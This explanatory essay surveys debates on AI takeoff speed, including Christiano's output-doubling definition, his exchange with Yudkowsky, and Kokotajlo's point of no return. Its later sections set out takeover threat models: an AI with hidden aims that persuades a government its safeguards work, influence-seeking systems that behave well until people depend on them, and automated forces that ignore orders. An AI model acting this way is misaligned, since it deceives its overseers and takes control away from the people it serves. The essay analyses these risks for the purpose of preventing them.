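| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
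| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

More than two fifths of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a group committed to the view that it is worth pursuing, and their answers raised the overall medians. Some AI sceptics did not take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to gauge opinion, not to offer well-founded predictions. Bostrom himself thought superintelligence soon after human-level AI was more likely than his respondents did.

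The survey's two cutoffs, two years and thirty years, make it almost impossible to tell who expected a takeoff of intermediate speed. A respondent who expected a takeoff of three days and one who expected twenty months would both count as "within two years". Someone who expected four years would be in the same group as someone who expected twenty-eight. The average answers were 19% for within two years and 62% for within thirty, so respondents on average put 43% on the period in between, and the survey doesn't show how they would have divided it.

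Müller and Bostrom also describe the two-year answer as a judgement about "a fast takeoff", although most of that two-year range counts as a moderate takeoff under the definitions in Bostrom's book.

### How neglected the middle was

The survey and the vocabulary of the time both support the complaint that people had overlooked takeoffs of intermediate speed. LessWrong's early wiki entry recognised only soft and hard takeoffs. On LessWrong's account, a soft takeoff should make it easier to keep control and end up with a friendly AI, while a hard one would proceed "without human control". Alexander drew a similar contrast between AI that "saunters lazily" past human level and AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February.

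But Yudkowsky had already described an intermediate scenario, his "intelligence combustion", and Hanson a transition lasting some years. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later wrote about takeoff for the research group AI Impacts, thought Bostrom's three categories were "seemingly in line with common usage", though he found the criteria for deciding that a takeoff had happened generally ambiguous. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), a popular explainer, gave example dates. In its moderate takeoff, AI takes one year to get from ordinary human ability to Einstein's level and six to reach superintelligence. The explainer describes this as uncomfortably little time to be sure of what we are doing.

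Readers who discussed the survey online had mixed reactions to a takeoff within two years. One was surprised that even 10% of a fairly general group of researchers would endorse it. Another thought it could easily happen by brute force, with developers scaling up a method that worked, which he called "quite a different thing from a hard takeoff". A third had expected a higher figure, since two years is more than enough to build a bigger data centre. A critic of Yudkowsky had no great difficulty with two years either, but said "weeks or hours" sounded to him like the work of a crank.

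A contributor to OpenCog, Ben Goertzel's project to build general AI, added that Goertzel expected progress to take months or years, with people involved throughout, because the system would need enormous amounts of computation and real-world experience. The contributor placed his own view between Goertzel's and Yudkowsky's. A handful of self-selected commenters can't show what most people believed, but their comments do show that a takeoff of a year or two was a familiar idea and that some of them considered it rather mild.

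The idea of a moderate takeoff already had a name before 2018, and Bostrom had given it an illustrative equation and a short account of a race between two projects. These writings contain no estimate of recalcitrance from data on AI research, and no scenario that follows particular developers and governments through the months of a takeoff. Bostrom wrote that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was "not yet well characterized", and his equation gives anything from one to nine years depending on that shape.

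## Slow takeoff defined by the doubling of world output

Bostrom's categories require someone to judge when a machine has matched people and when it has far surpassed them. Christiano avoided both judgements in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" by measuring world economic output. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same order at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He thought output would be a good indicator of the other effects of powerful AI, including large military advantages.

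The word "complete" in Christiano's definition means that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts. If the intervals could overlap, practically every takeoff would count as slow, because an economy that doubles in a single year has normally also doubled over the four years ending with that year. One early reader read the definition as allowing overlap and thought it trivially true.

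A quantity that doubles in n years grows by a factor of 2^(1/n) each year, which gives these rates:

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the figure for the present. Christiano put recent world growth slightly higher, at 3–4% a year, with 5.5% in the boom of 2006–07. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, more than three times that boom rate, and the world economy has never doubled nearly that fast. Hanson estimated that it doubled every fifteen years in the late twentieth century.

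World output can double in four years without growing by a steady 19% a year. For example, it could grow by 5% in the first year, then by 10%, 20% and 45%. If it doubled again in the fifth year, the takeoff would count as slow, even though annual growth had risen from an ordinary 5% to 100% in about four years.

The label therefore caused confusion from the start. One reader told Christiano that "slow takeoff" made him think of science fiction in which human-level robots have been walking around for decades. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about researcher Tom Davidson's later model, reports that he considers the term a misnomer, since gradual progress can also be fast. Christiano warned that the process would take only a few years and that people could easily fail to respond unless they prepared in advance.

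### Why slow means sooner

Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world more, and sooner. Suppose two people expect superintelligence in 2040. One expects a fast takeoff and thinks 2038 will look much like any other year. The other expects a slow takeoff and thinks the economy will already have doubled by about then, so AI must be transforming whole industries by the mid-2030s.

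Yudkowsky called this phrasing "disingenuous" when he went through the essay passage by passage in September 2021. The comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, so the large effects they predict are also further away, counting from 2021. He was right about what these people usually forecast. Christiano's claim still holds for the years just before superintelligence, and plans for managing a takeoff mostly concern those years.

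*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* explains that in a slow takeoff, people could test AI slightly below human level and involve governments before the situation became desperate. In a fast takeoff, all the safety work would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. But another reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that in a fast takeoff, the first AI that reliably does what its makers intend has only humans to contend with. In a slow one, it may have to compete with dangerous systems already in use while staying safe itself. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier.

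### AI output that triples every year

A later post on LessWrong argued that the growth curve Christiano needed looked strange. AI's contribution could rise steadily for years and still be too small to notice in world output until just before it became overwhelming. The takeoff would then be fast in economic terms even though the technology had developed slowly.

Christiano answered with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is just the sum of what AI produces and what humans produce. Suppose also that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the years around the point where AI catches up look like this:

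| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling begins in year 4, when AI produces as much as humanity does. Over the four years before that, world output grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling. But human output would normally grow too, and growth of 3% a year would raise the factor to about 2.2, so the takeoff counts as slow.

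The same reasoning shows why tripling is close to the boundary. Let AI output A multiply by g each year while human output stays at 1. World output starts to double within a year when

1 + gA = 2(1 + A), so A = 1/(g − 2)

and over the preceding four years it has grown by a factor of

(1 + A) / (1 + A/g⁴)

This factor equals 2 when g is about 2.97. If human output grows by 3% a year, the boundary rises to about 3.2. If AI output quadruples each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as humans. By then the economy has grown by only about 50% in four years, or 67% with human growth included, so the takeoff is fast. If AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year, the economy nearly triples in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output only doubles each year, world output never doubles within a year.

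People might not notice much difference between cases on either side of the line between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output quadruples each year and human output stays flat, world output grows by about 2%, 9%, 33% and then 100% in successive years. This "fast" takeoff gives about a year less warning than the "slow" one in the table.

When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, which in the model would imply a fast takeoff. He expected other factors to slow it down. Most importantly, he expected people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, as they already do. AI might manage short tasks long before long projects, so people would remain valuable for some time. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this effect alone would make the takeoff unambiguously slow. Another participant thought the effect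 was small enough to ignore, but said they would consider a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this.

Christiano thought that whether takeoff counted as slow would in practice depend largely on how much revenue general AI systems earned before they transformed everything. If they earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. If they earned only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI. He thought it fairly likely that some reasonable measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, mainly because people can disagree about what AI research is worth compared with other mental work.

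Adjusting for prices can also hide enormous differences in technology. Statisticians measure real output by comparing spending with the price of a basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half the basket ten times cheaper and the rest stays the same price. The basket then costs 55% of what it did, and the same spending buys 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the same spending still buys only about twice as much.

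The model also rests on the assumption that AI output keeps multiplying until it dwarfs human output. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found some support for this in economic theory. Many models that economists built to explain the steady growth of recent times imply explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour, because more capital yields more output, which pays for more capital. A similar loop involving ideas operated before 1880, when growth was accelerating. Christiano described AI as another, faster step in the accelerating growth "we are currently experiencing", a description that fits the long historical record better than the period since 1880.

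### The continuity argument

The substitution model shows what a slow takeoff would look like, while Christiano's reason for expecting one is that powerful technologies usually have weaker forerunners that are already useful. His argument runs as follows:

1. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would speed up growth, and add to military power, by almost as much.
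3. Someone would build it and use it as soon as it was worth the money.
4. The gap between AI that could drive growth of perhaps 50% a year and AI that could drive growth of 100% is probably years, rather than months or decades.

It follows that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already turned upside down.

To support the claim about money, Christiano imagined a project that could raise enough to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, he argued, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of absurd profits. He thought this kind of reasoning had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He wrote that he would have found the arguments for a jump in AI fairly persuasive if they had been anywhere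 near as strong as those for a jump in explosives.

He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Before AI became great at improving itself, it would be mediocre at it. AI would speed up AI research slightly at first, then significantly, and only later radically. By the time people left the process entirely, they would be adding only modestly to its output, so their departure would not suddenly remove a bottleneck.

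Yudkowsky objected that "before" might mean five days before rather than five years. He returned to his nuclear comparison, in which raising the multiplication factor only from 0.999 to 1.001 makes the reaction self-sustaining. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building AI systems in about ten thousand years, a very short time on an evolutionary scale. He thought the equivalent interval for AI might be a month, or an hour.

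Continuity doesn't settle how long a takeoff lasts, so Christiano needed a separate reason for expecting years, which he gave in his conversation with Yudkowsky. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it contributed about as much to progress as they did. If its usefulness had been rising smoothly until then, one could estimate how long it would take to double, and he thought it would take about a year rather than weeks. He asked why AI should overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds.

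After that, each advance would speed up the next. Christiano talked about doubling times of twelve months, then six, then three. This is the same curve as the two-year explosion that Yudkowsky's keyhole argument did not rule out.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives a reason to prefer this picture to a sudden start. Programmers were already using Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, so AI had begun to help with AI research, if only a little. A foom from that point would require a long gap in which better tools bring no further benefit, followed by a system that can do everything. Such a gap is possible, but it needs separate evidence. The essay adds that in many laboratories interns do most of the work while a brilliant professor solves a few problems for them, which suggests that a worker can do two thirds of research without being able to do all of it.

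Anthropic's reports that AI took on a growing share of its research during 2026 broadly fit a gradual handover. But the change took months, and the world economy can't double several times at that pace unless the rest of industry changes almost as quickly.

### Historical cases of a faster change

Christiano's definition can be applied to past growth. If world output once doubled in n years and had never before doubled in 4n years or less, the change was faster than a slow takeoff would be. AI Impacts searched for such cases in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It took estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, most of them compiled by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and calculated for each date how long the economy had taken to double. It then checked whether an earlier doubling, finished before this one began, had taken no more than four times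 as long.

The search found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and the data contain no earlier doubling within twenty-four thousand years. That period includes the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

The older case rests on very few data points. Near the end of the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. Doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken 45,000 years at that rate. AI Impacts therefore thought it unlikely that output had doubled within 24,000 years, but could not be certain.

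A third episode came close but doesn't qualify. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300 and had not doubled in the twelve centuries before 1300, but it had doubled in the twelve centuries that ended in 1200. Output also shrank between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may have been recovery.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list because growth had already sped up enough beforehand to make it a slow takeoff by this measure. All the jumps AI Impacts found happened at least five thousand years ago, a period for which the estimates are largely guesswork and spaced a thousand years or more apart. A note from May 2020 also warned that the group's spreadsheet was temporarily wrong, although the page was updated again that September. The findings are decent evidence that recent centuries contain no such jump, but much weaker evidence about how suddenly farming arrived.

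Christiano had meant his threshold to mark a change faster than anything in history, but he later accepted that it might have a precedent. He said that a takeoff just past the threshold would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

### The 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky

Christiano had described fast takeoff as growth that jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without pausing at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead", so nobody would record a year of 3,000% growth. If dismantling the solar system within days counted as a one-year doubling, he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

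Much of his case concerned regulation. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it, so AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. Perfect translation software would not open borders to foreign workers, and AI that could build houses would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. Weak AI would therefore do little for the economy, while an AI strong enough to kill everyone would act without seeking approval.

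Christiano thought a worldwide refusal to build things was improbable. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines as industries that AI could improve, and noted that some countries might welcome what others forbade. He thought the world economy would very likely grow by at least 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth that clearly came from AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast coming true.

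In 2008 Yudkowsky had contrasted "weeks or hours" with "years or decades". The question now was whether the world would first spend several years transformed by weaker AI. Neither he nor Christiano expected AI to pass human ability gradually over decades. A commenter who often explained the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, described it as the claim that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of its development. The same commenter thought the disagreement with Christiano was less about months or years than about whether a nearly-as-good system would come before AGI. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a thread of his short posts, Christiano pointed out that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that weaker systems won't transform the world first.

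### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky had already used in 2008. If AI just below human level were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the next improvement might transform the world.

He answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not engineering skill, and that their success depended little on science or on passing on knowledge. A small change could therefore greatly improve abilities that evolution had not selected for. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they would already have made any simple change that made a product ten times better.

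*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the chief executive creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Few profit-seeking companies would leave such an opportunity open for years.

Yudkowsky granted that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim directly at general ability. But he thought human evolution was still evidence about intelligence in general. A fairly small set of genetic changes, selected for chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, was enough for nuclear engineering. He concluded that some small improvements must open up many fields at once, and that AI researchers might find one. He thought Christiano's answer didn't explain why they would first spend years with a system general enough to double the world economy but not general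 enough to build a better AI.

The essay also compares timescales, though it calls the comparison "very unlikely and forced". About seven million years separate chimpanzees and humans, out of an evolutionary history of roughly five hundred million. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the economy in that time, so the takeoff would be fast in Christiano's sense.

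Christiano has the stronger argument in one respect. The example shows that large jumps are possible when nobody is trying to produce an ability, but a great many people are trying to produce this one. They may all, however, be pursuing methods slightly different from the one that works. Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers and the first atomic pile as breakthroughs that came from unusual prototypes, away from where most of the money was going. He also cited AlphaGo, a Go program built by a small team at the AI company DeepMind that had a great deal of computing power and little competition.

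Christiano saw AlphaGo as an example of what happens when a large laboratory enters a field previously left to individual programmers. He expected such leaps to become rare as spending rose. At the time, he estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions eventually. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if people went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

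### The probabilities and the bet

The two positions were less absolute than the argument suggests. Christiano gave a fast takeoff, by his own definition, a probability of about 30%, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports the figure as roughly one third. He gave 10–20% to the stranger kind of world Yudkowsky imagined. When he later set out the substitution model, he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, but nearly all of that was for takeoffs close to the boundary between fast and slow. His probability of a sudden leap out of an ordinary world had fallen below 10%.

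Yudkowsky gave no probability for a slow takeoff during the exchange, though he described its absence as "massively overdetermined". A sympathetic reader guessed that he would put the probability far below 30%, because AI would have to become good enough to double the economy, people would have to let it, and several years would have to pass without anyone building something much stronger.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a disagreement that events could settle before the end of the world. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. They agreed that a win would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, the base-two logarithm of the ratio between 16% and 8%, which would double the odds that an onlooker gave to his view.

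Yudkowsky won the bet. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI thought the result revealed little about capabilities because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The bet also doesn't bear directly on takeoff, since an AI can win a mathematics medal without adding to world output. Christiano had said in advance that a win would mainly persuade him that powerful AI was coming sooner.

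Onlookers moved towards Yudkowsky after the 2021 exchange, but not very far. In a small survey, the median rose from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) lowered the probability of a slow takeoff by about four points, to 69%. By April 2025 it stood at 57%. Kiely's related question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), is only about whether any four-year doubling will happen before 2050, and a copy from October 2025 shows 43%. Different people answered the two questions, so the figures need not agree. Together they suggest that many forecasters doubted growth would get that fast before 2050.

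Shorter timelines also make it harder for a takeoff to count as slow. For world output to double during 2030 in a slow takeoff, it would first have to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and very rapid growth soon afterwards, must therefore predict a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if AI improves smoothly. The definition also doesn't cover whether people lose control before output rises.

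## Loss of control before the economy accelerates

People trying to prevent an AI disaster need to know how long they have to do it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo defined the "point of no return" as the day they lose the ability to reduce AI risk much. He thought this day might come years before the economy grows fast enough to double world output in four years.

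Suppose a company's AI secretly has its own aims, and in 2030 it helps persuade the government that the existing safeguards work. Nobody checks again, so 2030 is the point of no return, even though the AI doesn't seize power until 2033.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that people would probably lose influence over a period rather than on a single day. One critic thought he should have started from that gradual loss, since any single date can only approximate it. Another reader suggested looking for the years in which the risk rises fastest, which seems more practical for planning.

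### Why output might rise too late

Kokotajlo developed the point in "Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds", also from 2020. He argued that faster growth and a loss of control would both result from AI becoming more capable, but that each would require particular abilities and take some time to follow once AI had them. He saw no good reason to expect the same abilities or the same delays in both cases, so growth might speed up years before or after the point of no return, though he thought the loss of control would probably come first.

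One reason is that new technology takes time to spread. To speed up the world economy, firms have to design products and robots, test them, build factories and compete with established companies that have already paid for their equipment. A political or military takeover might take less time. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. AI also has to be cheaper than human workers before it can replace many of them, while a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single brilliant AI adviser.

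Regulation could lengthen the delay. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. If he is right, a takeoff lasting a year or two could easily end while people still did most office work.

Some changes might not appear in economic output. In a cold war, governments might keep their best AI research secret instead of selling it. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety measures, while having little effect on growth. A reader added that an AI could manipulate people into working for it without paying them. Another quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output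 at first, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit.

Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thought other societies could no longer do much about it. Yet world output did not start growing much faster until around 1850. A reader objected that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

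### Output as a warning

Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return. He told Kokotajlo that companies might develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, and so put them to use in the months or years before substantially better AI arrived.

The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly people adopt AI compared with how quickly AI improves. Suppose AI able to raise growth noticeably appears in January 2030, and AI able to take control appears eighteen months later and needs six months to do so. If adoption takes three years, people lose control in January 2032, a year before growth rises. If it takes one year, growth rises in January 2031, which gives people a year's warning.

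Another defence of GDP is that it at least sets an upper limit. A reader argued that an AI controlling more than half of the world economy could probably win by force alone, however poor it was at persuasion. Forecasters could start from that level and adjust downwards for quicker routes to power. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could forecast output accurately enough for this, because output depends on the AI capabilities in question. He thought the share prices of AI companies were a significantly better signal than world GDP, though still not a great one. Investors can bid up shares before the expected profits arrive.

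He also proposed defining slow takeoff differently, by the conditions before the point of no return. A takeoff would be slower to the extent that smaller failures gave warning, many people worried about the risk, several projects shared the lead, their AI systems differed from one another, and the world had already become strange.

Kokotajlo gave two examples in which this definition and Christiano's give different results. In the first, weaker AI has alarmed everybody for years, but adoption is so slow that annual growth later jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition but a slow one by Kokotajlo's. In the second, a government and a technology company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. The takeoff is fast by Kokotajlo's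 definition because the point of no return passes quickly, but slow by Christiano's because output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

Kokotajlo's definition is closer to what people need to know to prevent a disaster, but it has no units, so two people could watch the same takeoff and disagree about whether it was slow.

### Whether one project could pull ahead

One way to reach the point of no return is for a single project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for the project to take over the world. A project can have this advantage without using it.

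In August 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a soft takeoff. He started from Christiano's picture of a change like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times as fast. He argued that a thirty-year lead has been enough for world domination since that revolution. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 could have defeated the entire world of 1910. At ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years, and technology projects often have leads of that length. He put the chance that some project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

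To stay ahead, the project would have to keep its discoveries to itself for years. Kokotajlo thought investors, a parent company or a government could pay for this, and he expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would. Christiano replied that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less, so it can buy less computing power and fewer of other people's inventions. Rivals that traded with one another would grow faster. He agreed, though, that a major world power could pull ahead of other countries and eventually win a war easily.

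Kokotajlo found the most serious problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. If a project has 30 discoveries that its rivals lack, and the rivals make 10 a year, the project is three years ahead. If the rivals start making 100 a year, the same 30 discoveries put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

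If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader can keep a three-year lead, because it speeds up first and its rivals follow the same path three years later. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, everyone speeds up together and the lead shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

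Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was likely if 30% of the important research happened inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The corporation would not have to fight the US government, because it might gain control of the government through lobbying and activism, with AI's help. He usually imagined that AI systems had already taken over the corporation. By 2021, though, he was more interested in points of no return, and the disaster he found most plausible was perhaps a version of one that Christiano had described in 2019.

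### Christiano's two failure stories

Christiano's *What failure looks like*, from March 2019, tells two stories set after people have put AI to work across society. Neither depends on a single project seizing power.

In the first story, people train AI systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A law enforcement system might reduce reported crime, for example, without preventing much actual crime. For a while people notice such problems and correct them. As the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to make the corrections, and that AI also pursues measurable goals. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence, and there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

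This story complicates the argument about GDP. People do get richer for a while, so output may well rise before they lose control. But the appearance of prosperity is one of the systems' goals, and any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Governments might therefore take the growth as a reason to carry on.

In the second story, training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well at first because good behaviour is the best way to gain influence. People eventually rely on them so much that society could not recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to go wrong, their failures disrupt others, and people quickly lose control. Christiano also described a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it.

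Loss of control might come with little warning. Christiano thought people might not respond properly until they saw a clear warning, such as a serious but limited disaster. But if they dealt well with every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one to warn them.

Both stories build gradually, but the second ends suddenly. Christiano did not say how long either would take. He wrote that he was "scared even if we have several years", and he expected faster progress to make both problems worse. If takeoff were fast enough, he thought similar failures would happen inside a single AI laboratory before the technology had spread.

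### Speed in the 2021 classification

By 2021 there were enough of these stories for the researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin to classify them. They compared seven scenarios by speed, whether one AI system or many took over, and what goals the systems pursued.

Two of the scenarios came from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes ways humanity could die out without any single person or machine causing it. In his "Production Web", companies' AI systems gradually form an economy that maximises production and uses up resources people need to survive. His "Flash Economy" is a faster version.

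| Scenario | Speed in the classification | How long it takes | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (one AI suddenly becomes superintelligent) | Fast | Very short; no figure | One system |
| Flash Economy | Fast | Several months to superintelligence; people depend on it by the second year | Many systems |
| Christiano's first story | Slow | Gradual, with no clear end | Many systems |
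| Another (outer) alignment failure story, also by Christiano | Slow | Gradual; no figure | Many systems |
| Production Web | Slow | Several years | Many systems |
| Christiano's second story | Slow | Gradual, then a rapid collapse | Many systems |
| Soft takeoff with a decisive advantage | Slow | Faster progress than today, without a jump; no figure | One system |

Clarke and Martin's classification has no intermediate speed. It sorts scenarios by continuity, calling them fast if AI capabilities jump suddenly, far beyond what past progress would suggest, and slow otherwise. The Flash Economy therefore counts as fast, although it fits the intermediate tempo better than most of the other scenarios. Its AI systems become superintelligent over several months, and in the first year many people receive free housing and food. By the second year, people depend on the systems completely and can no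 longer oppose them. The Production Web takes several years, so it also fits the intermediate tempo or lies just beyond it, but it counts as slow.

In the Flash Economy scenario, output grows explosively before people lose control, so rising GDP would be a warning sign perhaps a year ahead. But few people would be likely to see benefits such as free housing as a sign of danger.

Stories of slower failure had become prominent by then. In a survey aimed at leading researchers in AI safety and governance, respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and estimated the probability of each possible cause. On average they gave 16% to a sudden superintelligence, 18% to Christiano's first story and 16% to his second. They assigned most of the rest to war, misuse and other causes.

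In a follow-up post, Martin, with Clarke's help, pointed out that a very fast takeoff gives people no time to respond, while an account of a slow one has to explain why they respond badly for years. Companies might keep using dangerous AI because it is profitable, governments might fear falling behind rivals, or the evidence of danger might be ambiguous.

Whether that is plausible depends partly on the historical comparison. AI researcher Richard Ngo expected an unprecedented threat to produce unprecedented support for stopping it. Philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing more than thirty years later. Carlsmith noted that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which should make people respond faster.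 But if takeoff lasted two years, people could respond ten times as fast as they did to climate change and still be too late.

The slow scenarios do not specify how much time passes between the first serious warning and the point of no return, so they leave open how fast a response would have to be.

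## Takeoff measured by the share of tasks AI can do

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) estimated how far AI has to improve during a takeoff and how quickly it would improve. His median estimate for the length of a takeoff was about three years. Programmers at Epoch AI turned his equations into a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which anyone can run online with their own assumptions.

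### What Davidson took from biological anchors

Davidson extended Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which forecast when developers would be able to train AGI. He recaps her method in the full *Takeoff speeds report*.

Cotra first estimated how much computation developers would need to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. She relied on comparisons with biological systems, such as the human brain, and on trends in machine learning. Her median was 10^35 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, for AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Davidson thought AGI would be harder and used 10^36. The largest publicly known training run as of July 2022 used about 3 × 10^24.

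Cotra then projected when a training run would be large enough. Because algorithms improve, an operation in 2025 achieves more than one did in 2020, so she converted all computation into its equivalent with 2020 algorithms. This is the effective compute of a training run:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

If growth compounds continuously, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of the three factors. Cotra had each factor growing at about 28% a year at first, for a total of about 84%. Once spending on a single run reached 1% of US output, that spending would grow by only 3% a year, and the total would fall to about 59%.

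In Cotra's projection, hardware and algorithms follow steady trends, and AI does not speed up its own development before AGI arrives. Davidson instead made progress depend on research spending, which he expected to rise, and let AI do part of the research before it could do all of it.

### From 20% of tasks to 100%

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any work that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, such as a plumber's decisions about how to fix a leak. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

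"Readily" means that firms would profit from adapting the AI and their own working methods to the task, and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computer chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI that writes excellent emails doesn't count until it could write more than a billion a day.

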